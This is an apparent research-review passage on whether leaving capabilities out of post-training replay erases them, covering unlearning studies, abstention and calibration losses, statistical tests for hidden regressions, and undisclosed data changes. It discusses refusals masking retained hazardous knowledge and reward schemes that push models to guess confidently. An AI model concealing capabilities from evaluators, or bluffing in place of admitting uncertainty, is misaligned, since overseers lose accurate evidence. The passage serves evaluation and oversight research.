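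The same dot product is a problem for removing a capability by leaving it out of replay. Suppose a developer replays vaccine research but leaves out anything about making viruses more dangerous. Each replay step on the vaccine material would also tend to lower the loss on the hazardous material, because the two share facts, vocabulary and methods. The model would therefore still be partly rehearsing the hazardous material. To stop that, the developer would have to leave out the vaccine research as well.

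Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives several reasons why legitimate and hazardous knowledge overlap inside a model. Tasks of both kinds use the same technical terms and grammar, so the model's early layers process them in much the same way. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts can share neurons. The method tries to avoid damaging legitimate knowledge by finding the internal directions that harmless questions in the same field use most, and allowing only weight changes perpendicular to them. DeltaHippo protects old tasks in a similar way, but Ronchetti's method is meant to protect one kind of expertise while removing another.

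The method mainly changed which questions models with 3 to 4 billion weights would answer. The version that worked best on Qwen3.5-4B reduced the share of hazardous questions the model answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. On Granite 4.2 3B, the same version cut the WMDP score from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Wherever hazardous knowledge dropped substantially, general knowledge did too.

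Ronchetti reports that the models kept answering nearly all the harmless questions in the same fields, but this score measures only whether they answered, not whether they were correct. An ordinary version of the method, with no protection for harmless directions, also lost nothing on this score, so the comparison can't show how much the protection helped. The paper's claim of resistance to relearning has a similar weakness, because unlearning had lowered Qwen's WMDP score by only about a point, which left almost nothing for the model to regain.

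Separating hazardous and useful abilities would be easier if a model kept them in different places. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found that the order of pretraining can affect whether it does. They trained tiny two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, with earlier examples showing which one to copy. Some networks were trained on both tasks equally often throughout. For others, one task made up 90% of the data at first, and the mixture gradually became even.

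The researchers then trained the networks to refuse one task while still doing the other, which made up 10% of the new examples. Networks that had learned the tasks one after the other mostly refused the intended task. Those that had learned them together often refused both, especially early in this training. This matched a difference in their internal structure. Disabling the second layer's attention, which moves information between positions in the text, reduced accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2% in the networks with uneven training but left accuracy on the other task at 99%. In the networks with even training, it reduced accuracy on both tasks.

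These networks are far simpler than a language model, in which thousands of skills overlap and it is hard to tell which text teaches which skill. The finding would also help only with deliberate removal. An ability with its own internal directions tends to survive training on other things, so a hazardous capability represented separately from the others might be especially unlikely to disappear just because it was left out of rehearsal.

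### Neglect on its own

Nearly all the methods above are more forceful than leaving material out of post-training. They raise the loss on unwanted text, flatten the model's predictions, damage the weights or filter the original pretraining data. Two of the studies include a condition closer to simply leaving material out, but neither tested hazardous knowledge.

In the first, Jain and colleagues trained small models to write children's stories with requested features, including plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop producing twists. The mildest treatment, which they call filtering, comes closest to leaving twists out of the training data. They then retrained the models to write twists and compared them with a model pretrained without any. The table shows the percentage of stories that a classifier judged to have a twist.

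| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering, lower learning rate | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models still wrote twists after twists were left out of rehearsal. After 30 steps of retraining, 81% and 88% of their stories had a twist, compared with 44% after 300 steps for the control model, which had never been trained on twists. Part of that lead existed before the retraining. Most of the percentages appear to be counts out of 16 stories, so the smaller differences mean little, but the gap from the control model is large. The higher learning rate left fewer twists, which fits the evidence that high rates cause more forgetting.

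The second is the row for medical fine-tuning alone in the results for *Exclusive Unlearning*. That training rehearsed only medicine, and it made all four models answer more direct harmful requests. The share answered by the largest, OLMo 2 7B, rose from 0.0% to 6.0% on one collection and from 0.9% to 13.4% on the other. These figures measure willingness to answer, so they can't show whether the models' dangerous knowledge changed. They do show that if a developer leaves a capability out of rehearsal so that it fades, the model's refusals can weaken in the meantime.

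None of these studies shows that leaving a hazardous capability out of rehearsal during post-training has erased it. The evidence on harmless knowledge makes erasure seem unlikely at ordinary amounts of training. In a typical stage, a model loses the ability to answer only 5 to 10% of the questions it could answer before, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiment most of the lost answers were recoverable. The recoverable score in that experiment still fell from nearly 100% to 96%, so some facts may have been erased, and much longer training might erase more.

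Convincing evidence that omitting a capability from rehearsal removes it would have to show that a model post-trained without the material becomes as hard to teach as one that never learned it. A lower WMDP score after post-training would not be enough, because refusals, changes in answer format or loss of access to knowledge the model still has could also lower the score. O'Brien and colleagues have published filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, which makes the comparison possible. Researchers could post-train the unfiltered version as usual but without any biology, and see how far it moves towards the filtered one.

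## Could a capability be kept or lost without anyone noticing?

There are at least three ways post-training could change a model's abilities without anyone noticing. A developer may damage an ability by accident and never test for it. A developer may choose what to replay and not tell anyone. Or a model that writes its own replay text may leave out a skill that nobody chose to omit.

Researchers have observed accidental losses, such as the Qwen model whose multilingual score fell by 16.4% after legal training while two standard tests improved slightly. The other two cases are supported mostly by argument, not observation. Developers do leave details of their mixtures out of their reports, but this doesn't show that anyone hid a capability. GLM-5's developers, for example, say only that they mixed the teachers' prompts "in appropriate proportions". Marek and colleagues showed that self-generated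 replay can work well, but they didn't test rare skills.

### Saying "I don't know"

A model that can't decline to answer will make up answers when it lacks the facts, but few studies of forgetting test for this. Thede and colleagues listed what 13 earlier studies had measured. Nine tested factual knowledge, two tested whether models answered or declined, and none tested tool use or conversations over several turns.

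Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. They measured how often models declined to give a definite answer, and tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its post-training. On most kinds of question, the model declined more often after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then less often after the reinforcement learning that followed. But on questions with a missing detail, like the one about the dog, it declined much less often after supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions, but they didn't retrain the model to check.

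Two reasoning models abstained from answering 24% less on average than the models from which developers had made them, and they were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, so they may have lost the tendency to report doubt more than the ability to detect it. Another language model graded the answers and matched human judgements 88% of the time, so small differences between stages may be noise.

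The usual reward helps to explain the decline. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so training favours guessing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used this kind of reward to train four models on competition mathematics, and all four became much less likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable problems. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said it to only 8% of the problems in one set.

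When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the figure was 85%. The unanswerable problems were new training data, not replay. Accuracy on five tests of solvable mathematics was up to 7 points lower. The model also said "I don't know" to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but none of the tests included answerable factual questions, so it may have been declining those too. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly improved.

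Calibration seems to suffer as well, though the evidence is messier. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to each version of Tülu 3 and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The count rose from 63 for the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning. Near-certain correct answers became more common too, but the share of near-certain answers that were wrong also rose, from about 4% for the base model to 13% for the final model. The paper gives two different counts for the same base model, 38 and 63, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

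*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) traces the loss of calibration to a later stage of training. When it compared methods on identical data, a small Qwen model was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but not after reinforcement learning or DPO. Li, Du and colleagues point out in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) that researchers usually judge post-training methods only by the accuracy of the final answer. That measure wouldn't reveal a loss of calibration.

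Confidence needs to be tested after post-training, even if it was tested before. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine data mixtures and compared them before and after supervised fine-tuning. In models with a billion weights, the average correlation between the two stages was 0.59 for accuracy and 0.41 for confidence. In models with 240 million weights, confidence carried over better than accuracy (0.66 against 0.49), so small trial runs could be misleading about larger models.

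### Losses that look like noise

Developers can also miss losses in skills they do test. Suppose a model answers 108 of 200 questions correctly before a training stage and 96 afterwards, a fall from 54% to 48%. Treating the two scores as independent gives this standard error for the difference:

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.05, or 5 points

The 6-point fall is only 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 23% of the time, so most people would call the fall noise.

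But the scores aren't independent, because the model answered the same 200 questions both times. Suppose a question-by-question count, like that of Harmon and colleagues, shows 20 answers lost and 8 gained. If training had no overall effect on accuracy, each of those 28 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the changes:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (20 − 8)² / 28 ≈ 5.1

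A value that high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the same results now look like a real loss.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of the test, which here means calculating the chance of at least 20 heads in 28 coin tosses (1.8%). They used the test on models that engineers had modified to run faster, and it could detect falls in accuracy as small as 0.3%. They also found that rounding errors in the hardware can change a model's answers even when the model hasn't changed. A developer therefore has to compare how many answers became wrong with how many became right, and can't count every changed answer as damage.

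Pairing doesn't help much when a test is short, as tests of rare skills often are. If a model loses two answers out of 20 and gains none, its score falls by 10 percentage points, but chance alone would make both changes losses a quarter of the time. The model would have to lose five answers and gain none for the exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. A developer who checks 100 unaffected skills at that threshold could also expect up to about five false alarms.

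### Skills too rare to be replayed

Suppose a skill appears in one of every 100,000 documents that a model writes, and the developer replays 20,000 of them. The expected number of examples is 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2, and the chance that there are none is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%

The developer would need about 300,000 documents for a 95% chance of including at least one example.

Sampling settings can make this worse, because developers often generate text at a low "temperature", which makes likely tokens likelier. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. If a single token decided whether a document used the skill, a chance of 1 in 100,000 would shrink to about 1 in 14 million. Marek and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

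The skill may survive anyway, especially if the developer uses a KL penalty. The penalty covers every possible next token, including tokens that don't appear in the replay text, so it discourages changes to the weights those predictions depend on. If the rare skill uses the same weights, perhaps for grammar or arithmetic, the penalty protects it too. A skill also survives without the penalty if the new training doesn't change the weights it uses.

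The skills most at risk are those that share weights with the new task but not with the replayed text. When Llama was trained on Verilog, for example, its performance on VHDL, another hardware language, might have been more vulnerable than its performance on history questions.

In the Verilog experiment, the KL penalty protected science and general knowledge equally well whether it used substitute text or the model's own, but both kinds of text probably covered those subjects well. For rare skills, both the risk of loss and the protection are still conjectures. The closest observation is that self-generated replay failed in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but it failed because the examples were faulty, not because they were rare. A developer worried about a particular skill can search the generated text for examples of it and prompt the model for more if there are too few.

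### What a small, undisclosed choice could do

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small change in training data can alter a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of one base model on the same data in the same order, changing only 2.5% of the examples. They picked these either at random or with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each example affects a behaviour. The table shows their results for OLMo 2 7B, with ranges covering three sets of examples. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and a higher score means safer answers.

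| Change to 2.5% of the examples | HarmBench score | WMDP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.616 |
| Deleted | 0.806–0.825 | 0.617–0.639 |
| Given double weight | 0.816–0.863 | 0.600–0.619 |
| Answers rewritten to be safer | 0.838–0.859 | 0.610–0.635 |
| Answers rewritten to be less safe | 0.416–0.631 | 0.612–0.635 |

Deleting the examples made little difference, but rewriting their answers to be less safe cut the HarmBench score by as much as half. Even when the examples were chosen at random, the score fell to 0.631. A developer could therefore weaken refusals a great deal without changing any prompts, so a published list of the prompts wouldn't reveal the change. The WMDP score, which measures hazardous knowledge, wouldn't have revealed it either, because it barely moved in any run.

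These were changes to ordinary fine-tuning data, not to replay. Also, 2.5% is a large share for one behaviour, far more than the share of unsafe requests in Nemotron-Cascade 2's fine-tuning data.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can run experiments like these when developers publish their data. Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super are two models with open post-training data.

Reading the data isn't enough, though. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to find the examples responsible for seven of Olmo 3's behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a cut-down version on about 25,000 of the published examples, then retrained it without the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for a behaviour. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained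 wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't make the model say it less.

The search methods can work when the cause is concentrated in particular examples. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed risky financial advice with ordinary conversation, and the model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. After their best method removed half the data, the model gave none. They suspect that Olmo 3 had already learned most of the seven behaviours in an earlier training stage, which included conversations with an assistant. An outsider therefore needs the data from every stage to know what a model has rehearsed.

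Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. Luo and colleagues found that deleting examples had little effect, but they deleted only 2.5%, which may have left many refusals in the data.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, even if they keep the data itself secret. The official template covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, and has a section on synthetic data, so replayed material falls within its scope. But developers report the kinds of sources and broad size ranges, and the template has no entry for replay or for the mixture used in each stage. A developer could fill it in honestly without revealing whether the replay included refusals or virology.

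Testing for hazardous capabilities after every training stage would reveal more than testing only the finished model, because it would show when a score changed and what else changed with it. For example, if a model's WMDP score fell in the same stage in which it learned to refuse, evaluators would have reason to suspect that it still had the knowledge. Anyone can run these tests on Olmo 3, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, but evaluators of a closed model need the developer to share them.

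Evaluators can also look for traces of a capability in a model's internal activity at each stage. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on Olmo 3's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes made fewer errors after post-training than on the base model. By contrast, mistakes that Tülu 3 made with near certainty became more common during post-training. These results come from different models, but together they suggest that the information in a model's internal states and the information in its answers can change in opposite directions.

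### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would train copies of one model identically except for the amount of replay data for a single capability. It could start from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and compare the copies with the filtered one, which never learned the removed biology.

Researchers could give several copies of the unfiltered model the same long post-training, with replay making up 5% of the data. The biology would make up 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1% of the data, and general text would fill the rest of the 5%. The total amount of replay, the new data, its order and the learning rate would have to be the same for every copy, so that the copies differed only in the mix of replayed text. Since training on related material can also help preserve a skill, a further set of runs should leave out neighbouring subjects such as medicine.

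Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. McNemar's test can show that two particular models differ, but not that replay caused the difference. The number of questions matters too. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number is:

questions needed ≈ 6.2 × share of answers that change / (fall in accuracy)²

If 14% of answers change, as in the earlier example, detecting a 3-point fall takes about 960 questions and a 1-point fall about 8,700.

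The researchers would then take three measurements. They would test performance with several question formats, so that a change of format doesn't look like lost knowledge. They would train probes to look for the old answers in the model's internal activity. And they would retrain each copy on half of the biology facts, test it on the other half, and compare its progress with that of the filtered model. The combination of results would show what had happened:

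| Performance | Internal trace | Relearning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Present | Not needed | The model kept the capability |
| Worse | Present | Fast | Loss of access |
| Worse | Not found | Fast | The knowledge remains in a form the probe can't read |
| Worse | Not found | As slow as in the filtered model | Training probably erased it |

Testing four replay shares with five seeds each seems manageable. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 GPU-hours for each reinforcement-learning run on a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. At that rate, the 20 runs would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, although longer training would take more.

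The same runs could test whether an omission is detectable. A second team would receive the finished models without seeing the training mixtures and try to identify the ones trained without biology replay. The team could start with standard benchmarks alone, then add earlier checkpoints, probes and retraining. If they succeeded only with the extra access, outside evaluators would know what access to request from developers.
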